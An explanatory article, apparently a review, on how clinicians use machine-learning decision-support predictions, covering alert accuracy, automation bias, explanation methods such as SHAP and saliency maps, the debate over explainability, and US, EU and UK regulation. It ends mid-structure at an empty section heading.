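# Machine-Learning Decision Support in Medicine: How Clinicians Use Predictions and What Explanations Can Ensure

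## How a prediction reaches a clinical decision

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. The advice can be a warning about two drugs that interact, a mark on an X-ray, a percentage risk of a heart attack or a suggested dose. In a machine-learning system, it comes from a model, which is a mathematical function fitted by a computer to the records of earlier patients. Often the screen also shows an explanation of how the model arrived at its output. No model is right about every patient, so safety depends on how clinicians respond to both correct and incorrect advice, and on whether anything on the screen helps them distinguish between the two.

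### From written rules to learned models

Clinical decision support programs go back to the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) sorts them into two families. In a knowledge-based system, experts write down the medical content, usually as IF-THEN rules such as "if the patient takes drug X and the doctor orders drug Y, show a warning." In the other family, a statistical or machine-learning method derives the link between input and output from data. Both families have three parts: a base (the rules or the model, with its data), an engine that applies the base to a patient's record, and a channel, such as a website or a window in the electronic record, through which the clinician sees the result.

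DXplain, a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston has developed since the 1980s, belongs to the older family. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, describe a knowledge base of more than 2,680 disease profiles and more than 6,100 clinical findings, connected by hundreds of thousands of data points. The clinician picks the patient's findings from DXplain's vocabulary, and the program returns a ranked list of diagnoses. Clicking a diagnosis shows the findings that support it and others that would strengthen the case for it.

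When DXplain makes a mistake, its developers can often identify the faulty entry. One patient in their test had a tear in the wall of the aorta and had been in pain for three weeks. The program ranked the correct diagnosis lower because its profile of the disease counted such long-lasting pain too heavily against it, an error that someone can fix by changing the weight in the profile.

A learned model has no such entry to correct. Suppose a hospital wants to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Developers collect past patients' records (ages, drugs, blood results) and label each one by whether the injury followed. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may be a dozen or many millions, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model retains whatever patterns in those records helped predict the label, whether or not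 they make medical sense. With deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, people do not even choose the variables in advance. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that these networks form their own intermediate features from raw images and signals.

Hand-written rules are slow to encode and update, and they leave limited room for tailoring advice to one person, according to *Therapy Decision Support Based on Recommender System Methods* (2017). The same paper warns that the clinical data from which models learn are patchy and mixed in type. Baydili and colleagues note that machine-learning models have not consistently beaten well-specified conventional statistical models, particularly in studies with few patients or weak validation. Most decision support in use still consisted of rule-based alerts, according to *Generative artificial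 intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025).

### One patient, from record to action

Take an invented patient, a 67-year-old man two days after bowel surgery, in a hospital that runs the kidney model.

First, nurses record the patient's blood pressure and urine output, and the laboratory adds the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The model can use only what is in the record, and records have gaps. Sutton and colleagues describe a system meant to ensure that patients were vaccinated after their spleens were removed. It checked for the operation on each patient's problem list, but 71% of the patients whose records mentioned the operation did not have it on that list.

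From these entries the model computes a score, say 0.34, which the software presents as a 34% risk of kidney injury within 48 hours. The score triggers an alert because it is above the hospital's threshold of 0.25. The hospital chose that threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms, not from a physiological cutoff, and another hospital could reasonably choose a different one.

The system then displays the result, which may appear in a window that blocks the screen until the doctor responds, or as a coloured figure in a column that she may never open. Sutton and colleagues found that warnings about drug interactions vary widely in this way. Under a common design rule, the "five rights", the right information should reach the right person in the right format, through the right channel and at the right time.

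The doctor now has to judge the prediction. She may have information the model lacks, for example that the patient has been taking ibuprofen from his own bag, which raises the risk, or that his catheter was blocked overnight, which makes the low urine figure an artefact. She then either acts, by stopping the ibuprofen, giving fluids and repeating the blood test, or leaves the plan alone. Only this last step affects the patient, so even a very accurate score does not help him if it arrives after the doctor has gone home. Baydili and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assess the whole path from test to decision, with a named user, a named action and a measurable result at the end.

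### Four uses

The kidney warning is an alert, which means that software checks the record and interrupts someone when a condition holds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives the simple rule-based example of flagging low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. Clinicians do not ask for alerts, and when none appears they have no particular reason to look for a problem.

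Software that serves as a second reader of an image works differently, because the clinician is already looking at the image. When the software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist checks the mark against the same image the software analyzed. Checking is seldom as easy with a risk score built from two hundred entries in a patient's record.

Ranking puts patients in order. A scan with a suspected brain bleed may move to the top of the radiologist's list, or a clinic may call the hundred people with the highest predicted risk. Ranking errors are hard to notice because a patient whom the model scores too low waits longer but doesn't get a wrong diagnosis.

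Treatment recommendations come closest to the decision. The FDA guidance mentions a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such advice is also the hardest to judge right or wrong. A biopsy can check a cancer diagnosis made from a scan, but nobody observes how a patient would have fared on a treatment they did not receive.

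### Where large language models fit

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are also learned models. They take in and produce free text, whereas a conventional predictive model returns a number for one fixed question. Developers can apply them to any of the four uses, and to tasks surrounding the decision, such as summarising a record. Their most natural role is as a consultant the clinician can argue with.

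Feldman and colleagues compared two language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, with DXplain on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, the correct diagnosis was among the top 25 suggestions in 26 cases for DXplain, 23 for GPT-4 and 21 for Gemini 1.5. None of the differences was statistically significant, the team belongs to the laboratory that built DXplain, and the language models date from early 2024, so the ranking is of historical interest only. The difference in labour is more informative. To use DXplain, six physicians had to extract findings from the case descriptions and two more researchers had to translate them into the program's vocabulary, while the language models could use the text as written. The team suggests combining the two approaches, so that a language model extracts the findings and DXplain generates diagnoses from them.

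Free-text answers to the same question can vary, and Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent output can omit a critical alternative, build on a false premise in the question or sound more certain than is justified. Free text also has no threshold to adjust, and somebody must decide whether it counts as correct; Feldman's team needed a list of acceptable synonyms for every diagnosis. "Agentic" systems also retrieve evidence, select tests and carry out several steps in sequence, so a clinician may see only the final result. Regulators have not settled how to handle these problems. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for comment on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to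 require some of these devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks.

### What "accurate" means for 1,000 patients

Suppose an alert system screens 1,000 patients for an illness that 50 of them have. The alert fires for 80% of the patients with the illness (its sensitivity) and does not fire for 90% of those without it (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
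| Ill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not ill | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A clinician who sees an alert does not know whether the patient is ill, so she needs to know how likely the alert is to be true. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of alerts that concern patients who really are ill, which here is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. About 70% of alerts are therefore false, even though both headline percentages sound high. This happens because the illness is rare, so 10% of the large healthy group is more people than 80% of the small ill group.

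In a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same system would produce 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, a predictive value of 67%, if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A hospital can also raise the alert threshold. If that lowered sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 98%, the original ward would see 30 true alerts and only 19 false ones, but 20 ill patients would go without a warning instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms, which accuracy figures don't measure.

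Overall accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly, is a poor measure of how useful the alert system is. The system classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but a program that never fired would classify 950 correctly while missing all 50 patients it should have flagged.

False alerts also affect how clinicians treat true ones. Sutton and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many insignificant warnings start to dismiss warnings regardless of their importance. A doctor who dismissed all 135 alerts unread would be right about 95 of them, so the habit is easy to acquire.

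A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 34% risk, about 34 in 100 turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients correctly without being well calibrated. If every score were twice the true risk, the sickest patients would still have the highest scores, and the hospital could get the same alerts by adjusting the threshold. But a doctor who read "34%" would plan for a one-in-three chance of illness when the patient's real risk was 17%.

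### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the clinician's decision moves towards the advice. A doctor can distrust a program and follow it anyway because the ward is full, so a rise in one does not establish a rise in the other.

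For numerical decisions the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the surgical patient needs gentamicin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. The doctor plans 400 mg, the software suggests 280 mg, and she orders 310 mg. The weight of advice is (310 − 400) / (280 − 400) = −90 / −120 = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the suggestion. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 400 mg and 1 if she had ordered 280 mg. An order of 250 mg, beyond the suggestion, gives 1.25, and an order of 430 mg, in the opposite direction, gives −0.25. The formula is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, because the denominator is zero. Nicolson and colleagues, who studied estimates of the age of a foetus from ultrasound images, left out cases in which the two were less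 than a week apart. Averages can also be ambiguous, since a mean of 0.5 could come from a group of doctors who all moved halfway to the suggestion, or from one in which half adopted it outright and half ignored it.

Judging a weight of 0.75 requires knowing whether 280 mg was the better dose. Over-reliance means following advice that is worse than the clinician's own judgement, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is better. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Because the advice is compared with the clinician's own judgement, advice that is somewhat wrong can still be worth following if the clinician alone would have been further off.

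Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. The FDA guidance distinguishes errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them. In the table, the 95 false alerts can lead to errors of commission, and the 10 cases with no alert can lead to errors of omission. The guidance also states that the bias is stronger when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to weigh other information. Its only citation for this is a 2004 conference paper published by an aeronautics society, which is weak evidence for a claim about medicine.

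US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA does not consider software for time-critical decisions able to meet this condition. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

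### Sound decisions that turn out badly

Clinicians decide on probabilities, so a patient's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the decision was good. A doctor who orders a cheap and nearly harmless blood test after every alert will find nothing seven times in ten, but she is right to order it each time. Her colleague dismisses an alert without opening the record, and the patient stays well only by luck. If he does the same with every alert, he will miss 40 ill patients out of 135. A third doctor examines a man who has no alert, finds nothing wrong and sends him home. The man is in fact ill, as are ten of the 865 patients without an alert, or about one in 87. The decision to send him home was still sound, given everything the doctor could have known.

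Nicolson and colleagues build part of this distinction into their measure. They count a clinician as relying on the model if her second estimate is closer to the model's than her first was, and they count the reliance as appropriate if the model was closer to the truth than her first estimate. They do not consider whether her final estimate improved. For example, if a sonographer puts a pregnancy at 30 weeks, the model estimates 25, and the truth is 28, the model is off by three weeks and she is off by two. Any move towards the model's estimate then counts as over-reliance, even if she moves to 28, the correct answer. The measure also requires the true answer, which nobody has at the bedside. It can show how well a group of clinicians sorted good advice from bad over many cases, but not whether one of them made a careless decision.

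### What an explanation can look like

To help with that sorting, many systems add an explanation to the prediction. The common kinds are these:

- A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the prediction, for instance so much for the creatinine result and so much for the patient's age.
- A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks the parts to which the model's output is most sensitive.
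- Similar past cases are images or patients from the training data that resemble the present one, with their known diagnoses beside them.
- A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the creatinine value at which the kidney alert would not have fired.
- A written rationale is a passage of text that gives reasons for the output.

Explanations differ in how much they leave to the reader. A saliency map shows which parts of an image the model was sensitive to but not what it found there, as Nicolson and colleagues point out, so the clinician has to interpret it. A written rationale includes an interpretation, which may be wrong. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), two clinicians reviewed the explanations that language models gave for their readings of electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical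 activity. They judged 23 of 40 from GPT-4o and 20 of 37 from Gemini 2.5 Pro completely incorrect. Those models are no longer current, but even a model with better medical knowledge could give a rationale that is medically sound and still misdescribes what produced its answer. An explanation that does match what drives the output is called faithful.

### Which evidence answers which question

Researchers use technical tests to assess whether explanations are faithful, altering a model or its inputs and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. These tests don't require clinicians, so they cannot show what anyone would do with the explanation. Before any test, researchers argue why an explanation should make a system safer, or why it could not, and identify the assumptions that then need to be checked.

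In experiments called vignette studies, clinicians see the advice and decide on written or displayed cases instead of real patients. The researchers know the right answers and control which advice is wrong, so they can measure over-reliance and under-reliance directly. However, the setting is artificial, with no patient to examine and no one waiting. Simulated wards restore some of the pressure, and researchers can use eye tracking or ask clinicians to think aloud to learn how they reached a decision as well as what they decided.

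Audits compare a model's errors across groups of patients, and can show that a model with acceptable average performance does poorly for people who were scarce in the training data. Researchers need trials and evaluations in live care, where every step from data entry to action has to work, to learn whether patients fare better when a hospital uses a system. When a system makes no difference, researchers can rarely tell why from outcome figures alone. They can find out by observing and interviewing staff at work to learn who receives the alert, who has time to question it, and who is blamed for ignoring it.

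## The argument that explanations make decision support safe

A flawed or misunderstood recommendation can be fatal to a patient, so clinicians must be able to understand and verify how a model arrived at it. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, starts from this argument. Delegates made a similar case in March 2025 at a workshop of the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They expected explanations to let clinicians accept or override a recommendation with confidence, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*.

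The kidney alert shows how this is supposed to work. The model gives the surgical patient a 34% risk, and a feature attribution beside the score ranks low urine output as the largest contributor. The doctor remembers the blocked catheter, asks a nurse to flush it, measures the output again and leaves the patient's treatment unchanged. The explanation helped her find the bad input, but only because six conditions were met.

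| What must be true | How it could fail here | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | The score really came from the fact that someone ordered a blood test at 3 a.m. | Technical tests |
| The doctor understands it | She takes "urine output" to mean that more fluid would lower the risk | Interviews, think-aloud studies |
| A wrong prediction yields a visibly wrong explanation | The listed inputs are all sensible and the prediction is still wrong | Technical tests that compare explanations of right and wrong predictions |
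| She notices | She reads the percentage and skips the list | Experiments with deliberately wrong advice, eye tracking |
| She has independent grounds to judge | Nobody told her about the catheter | Experiments that vary what clinicians know |
| She has the time and authority to act | She has twelve other patients, or ward rules require treatment after every alert | Simulated wards, live evaluations, workplace studies |

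### Where the chain is weakest

Many well-known explanations are post-hoc: a separate method produces them after the model makes its prediction. They can therefore differ from what the model did. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists instability and limited fidelity among the common failures. Even a faithful attribution describes the model, but a doctor can easily read it as a description of the patient. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may take a correlation in the explanation for a cause.

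The hardest premise to defend is that wrong predictions come with visibly wrong explanations. A faithful explanation would contain something odd if an input were faulty, as with the catheter, or if the model depended on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the diagnosis. But often the inputs are correct and relevant, and the patient's outcome still differs from the prediction. If the kidney model is well calibrated, about 66 of every 100 patients with a score of 34% never develop the injury, and their explanations may look just like those of the 34 who do. A more faithful method would not help, because the inputs it showed would still look sensible. In a recent editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) make the general point that an explanation can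 be persuasive and still provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

Clinicians need attention and some suspicion to notice a strange explanation, and in an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from deliberately biased models. To judge an explanation, they also need knowledge that they did not get from the system. Hospital staff are therefore least able to check a model when they are least sure of the answer, which is also when the hospital has most to gain from using one. Delegates at the MHRA workshop added that clinicians may start to doubt their own judgement when they override a system.

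The protection fails if any one premise fails. Suppose each premise holds for 90% of wrong predictions, given that the ones above it in the table hold. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the doctor has time to act in only 10% of cases, the chance falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 6%. Making the explanation perfectly faithful would then raise it only to 6.6%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so better heatmaps add little protection on a ward where doctors rarely have time to use them.

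The benefit is smaller still, because a doctor catches some errors without help. Suppose she would reject 40 of 100 wrong predictions unaided. If the chain holds for 53% of the other 60, explanations help her catch about 32 more. But a convincing explanation could persuade her to accept some of the 40, and an odd one could lead her to reject a correct prediction. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Whether explanations help on balance depends on how many more errors they help her catch and how many they lead her to make.

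### What clinicians ask for

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Few researchers had previously asked clinicians what they wanted from an explanation. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each and used imaginary tools. Intensive-care staff imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and emergency staff imagined a score that put a generally well-looking patient in a high-risk group. The interviewers asked both groups how they would decide whether the warning was valid.

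The clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction so they could compare these with their own assessment. They accepted errors as long as they could see why a model fell short, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They also regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and suggested that a system should report only results with very high certainty. They liked similar past cases as an aid to diagnosis, but not in settings as hurried as theirs. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that an explanation should be brief and relevant to what the clinician does next.

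Two of the findings fit poorly with the safety argument. First, the clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Someone who wants to justify following advice needs reasons that sound right, and those may not help them find out that the advice is wrong. Second, continued use depended on a tool's record with the clinicians' own patients, from which they hoped to develop "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited." They could develop that sense from experience, without any explanation.

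The team also proposes a consistency test, in which an explanation should change discernibly when the prediction changes, but not merely because developers built the model differently. This is a reasonable minimum, but an explanation can change without looking wrong. The interviews were a pilot with a small convenience sample of clinicians, most of whom already knew about clinical machine learning, and none of them used a working tool. The interviews are good evidence of what such clinicians expect to find useful, but they do not show whether it would help them catch errors.

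### Validation or explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against relying on explanations at the bedside. They think current methods can help people understand a model in general but not judge a single prediction. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who take the other side in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise the objection as being that users often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, and fall back on an unwarranted intuition. For example, a doctor who sees a heatmap may assume that the model found what she would have looked for. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on a 2022 test of saliency maps, also considered them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to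 Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

Ghassemi and her co-authors argue that hospitals and regulators should rely on thorough validation rather than explanations. This includes external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a different place or period than the patients whose data were used to build it.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, draws a similar conclusion from the history of medicine. He thinks careful evidence of a system's accuracy in a defined use should count for more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still not settled. Plausible theories of disease have also led doctors to treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

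Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace trials, but they do not think medicine has to choose between them. Trials are slow and expensive, their patients are often unrepresentative, and their results can go out of date quickly. An explanation might expose a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also think models are more like radiography machines than drugs, because only specialists may operate the machines, and they need to know something about how a machine works to control its failures. One could add that a tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can change with the laboratory equipment, the recording habits and the mix of patients, so a good trial of a model in one hospital is weaker evidence for the next.

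Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about single patients applies mostly to images. A pixel means nothing alone, but a clinician knows what a body mass index or a glucose result means and can consider whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. She can then weigh the explanation against other evidence, as she already does when a scan suggests an infection and the blood tests don't. Cinà and colleagues concede that users fall for explanations that confirm what they already believe, but they argue that the remedy is training, just as researchers' misuse of p-values calls for training rather than abandoning significance testing.

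The reply about records is convincing as far as understanding goes, but it doesn't support the premise about visibly wrong explanations, since a high glucose result can be a good reason for a prediction that turns out to be false. A doctor can't learn from validation which of today's alerts to dismiss either, but she can learn that about 70% of a system's alerts are false, and so how sceptical to be of alerts in general. The two sides disagree about whether explanations help her sort alerts better than she could with her own knowledge and a known error rate, and neither side's argument can settle that without experiments.

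### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2019) wants to remove the need for a separate explanation. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. She also shows saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, where the map for the correct label looks much like the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the second map would have no reason to suspect the label.

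Her alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for its own workings to serve as the explanation, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds up a few points. Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score. They accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, and would weigh the tradeoff case by case. HealthExec, a trade publication, describes an article in which Babic and colleagues call enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare overstated, but prefer interpretable models, even less accurate ones, where patients are owed a fair procedure.

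An interpretable model's explanation is faithful by construction and usually easier to understand. It also lets the doctor see what the model leaves out. If a kidney score uses eight variables and none of them is a drug, she can tell that it doesn't account for the patient's ibuprofen. That would be harder to see from a ranked list of the most influential of two hundred inputs. Still, a transparent score can be wrong about a patient because of something its variables don't capture, and the doctor may not have time to read it. Interpretable models are also much harder to build for raw images.

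### Explanations away from the bedside

Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use explanations as part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This role doesn't depend on a clinician catching an error during a shift. Their example is a model that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. Explanations can help engineers and clinicians check whether the model depends on clinically relevant inputs, and the results are used as evidence alongside performance tests and other safeguards. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for this but cannot assure safety by themselves.

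This claim is more modest than the bedside argument and easier to defend, because the people who examine the model have weeks instead of seconds, can look at thousands of cases and can delay its release. They might miss a dependence on the hour of the blood test in one patient's explanation, but it would stand out across a thousand. The same reasoning applies when developers use explanations for debugging in general.

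*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes how explanations could be used within two existing safety standards of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Summaries of which inputs matter most would go into the hazard log, explanations of individual predictions would support the safety case, and staff would watch for changes in the pattern of explanations after release. The proposal comes from one independent researcher, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so it shows where such evidence could be filed but not that it prevents harm.

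Explanations can also serve accountability. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations help settle how responsibility is divided between the practitioner or hospital and the manufacturer. Patients have a different interest in explanations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. According to *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, this information need not include a causal account, but can cover how developers chose the model and collected the data, which features they considered, and what effects they expect. A leaflet with that content might inform patients well without helping doctors recognise false alerts.

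### How regulators use the argument

In the United States, the argument underlies the exemption of some decision-support software from device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created the exemption, and *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation, lists its four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The maker must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

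The clinician's review thus replaces the regulator's. If she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, neither review protects patients. The criterion's wording concerns what the software is for, and the FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their design meets it. Software that analyses images fails another criterion, so adding a heatmap cannot exempt it from regulation.

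The FDA published revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It recommends that, to meet the review criterion, the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the inputs and the data quality they require. A plain-language description should cover the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether these apply to their own patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values for the patient. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the algorithm is. The FDA also recommends presenting the most relevant information first, to avoid overload.

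The recommendations don't require a feature attribution, although the FDA thinks it helps clinicians to see how the logic was applied to the individual patient. Much of the recommended information is validation evidence, so in practice the FDA's idea of reviewing "the basis" overlaps with what Ghassemi and her co-authors want. The FDA's request for information about missing values also resembles what the Toronto clinicians wanted to know.

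The revision also moved time pressure from the criterion on recommendations, where the 2022 guidance had treated it, to the criterion on independent review. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, and gives automation bias as its reason for considering both factors. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach to such software stays the same, and that the FDA still hasn't clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

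The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it will oversee software that recommends one for acute back pain after an injury. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device. The agency gives no cut-off in hours, so the maker of a 48-hour kidney warning would have to reason from examples like these.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires makers to design a system so that the organisations deploying it can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions on its accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system. These articles address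 people's ability to understand and override a system more directly than the US criterion does, but they don't require makers to show that people can recognise a wrong output from its explanation.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right applies to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, but not to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Because the affected person receives the explanation after the decision, it helps more with accountability than with preventing errors.

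Device makers don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date applies to AI in products already under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

The report of the UK's MHRA workshop, which is explicitly not formal policy, contains both sides of the argument. Participants feared that poor explanations would lead to blind trust, automation bias or defensive medicine. But the report also notes, from the agency's earlier work, that explanation methods often add a layer of interpretation without showing how the model itself works, which can increase the risk of human error. Delegates warned that too much detail may reduce clinicians' confidence, and that a little knowledge can make them overconfident.

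They tried out these ideas on OncoFlow, a system that extracts a cancer patient's details from the record and matches them to treatments in guidelines and other sources. Participants found it useful to see the system's reasoning step by step, with more detail on request. They also wanted it to make clear what it had not taken into account, because a system that reads only the record may miss a patient's social circumstances or preferences.

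The group recommended that the MHRA consider separate explainability criteria for each kind of user, and some participants suggested a standard template for written explanations. Participants were less sure how a human overseer could detect errors in a model's logic in practice, and they asked for careful testing of explanation tools with their intended users. The MHRA says the insights will inform the National AI Commission, which is to help create a regulatory framework for AI in healthcare.

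## Technical tests of explanation methods

Researchers can test two premises of the safety argument without clinicians: that an explanation is faithful, and that a wrong prediction comes with a visibly wrong explanation. How a method can fail depends on how it produces its explanations.

### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

Shapley attribution adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the patient's features, and the payout is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline, usually the average prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates SHAP, the best-known version, with a patient whose predicted risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age might add two percentage points and blood pressure four, while current medication subtracts one,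 which adds up to the full five-point difference.

The share of a feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's prediction when only the features in S are present. The sum runs over every such set. The result is the average change in the prediction when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

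Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from two features. Feature A is an order for a test of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and feature B is a fever. The predicted risk is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.20 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone and 0.50 with both.

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
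| B first, then A | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| Average (the share) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to 0.40, the gap between the prediction of 0.50 and the baseline of 0.10. The lactate order gets the larger share, but ordering the test doesn't cause sepsis. Doctors order it for patients who already look unwell, so the feature partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. Cancelling the order would lower the prediction to 0.10 without changing the patient's condition.

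The shares don't show whether the prediction is right, either, because they are calculated entirely from the model's outputs. If the patient turns out to have a harmless virus, the shares are still 0.25 and 0.15. They are also a poor guide to the next patient. A doctor who reads "fever, 0.15" would expect fever to raise the risk, but fever doesn't change this model's output unless a lactate test has been ordered.

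The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from four here to more than a million with 20 features, so software usually takes shortcuts. It must also define what "absent" means for a feature such as blood pressure, which every patient has, and it often substitutes values from other patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the "average" patient may not resemble a typical one, and that the shares can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. For those patients, a small error in the score can determine whether an alert fires.

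### Heatmaps from gradients

A gradient saliency map gives each pixel a number that measures how much the model's score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. If an image has two pixels and the model's score is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is (3, 0.5), so the map would show the first pixel six times as strongly as the second. A deep network is far from linear, so its gradient is accurate only for tiny changes to the given image. The gradient can be close to zero where the evidence is strongest, because a score already near its maximum barely changes with a little more evidence.

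*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants of the saliency map. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often a black one, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid in which each cell summarises a region of the image. Its maps therefore look like soft blobs, which many people find easier to read than scattered bright pixels.

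### Prototypes, counterfactuals and written reasons

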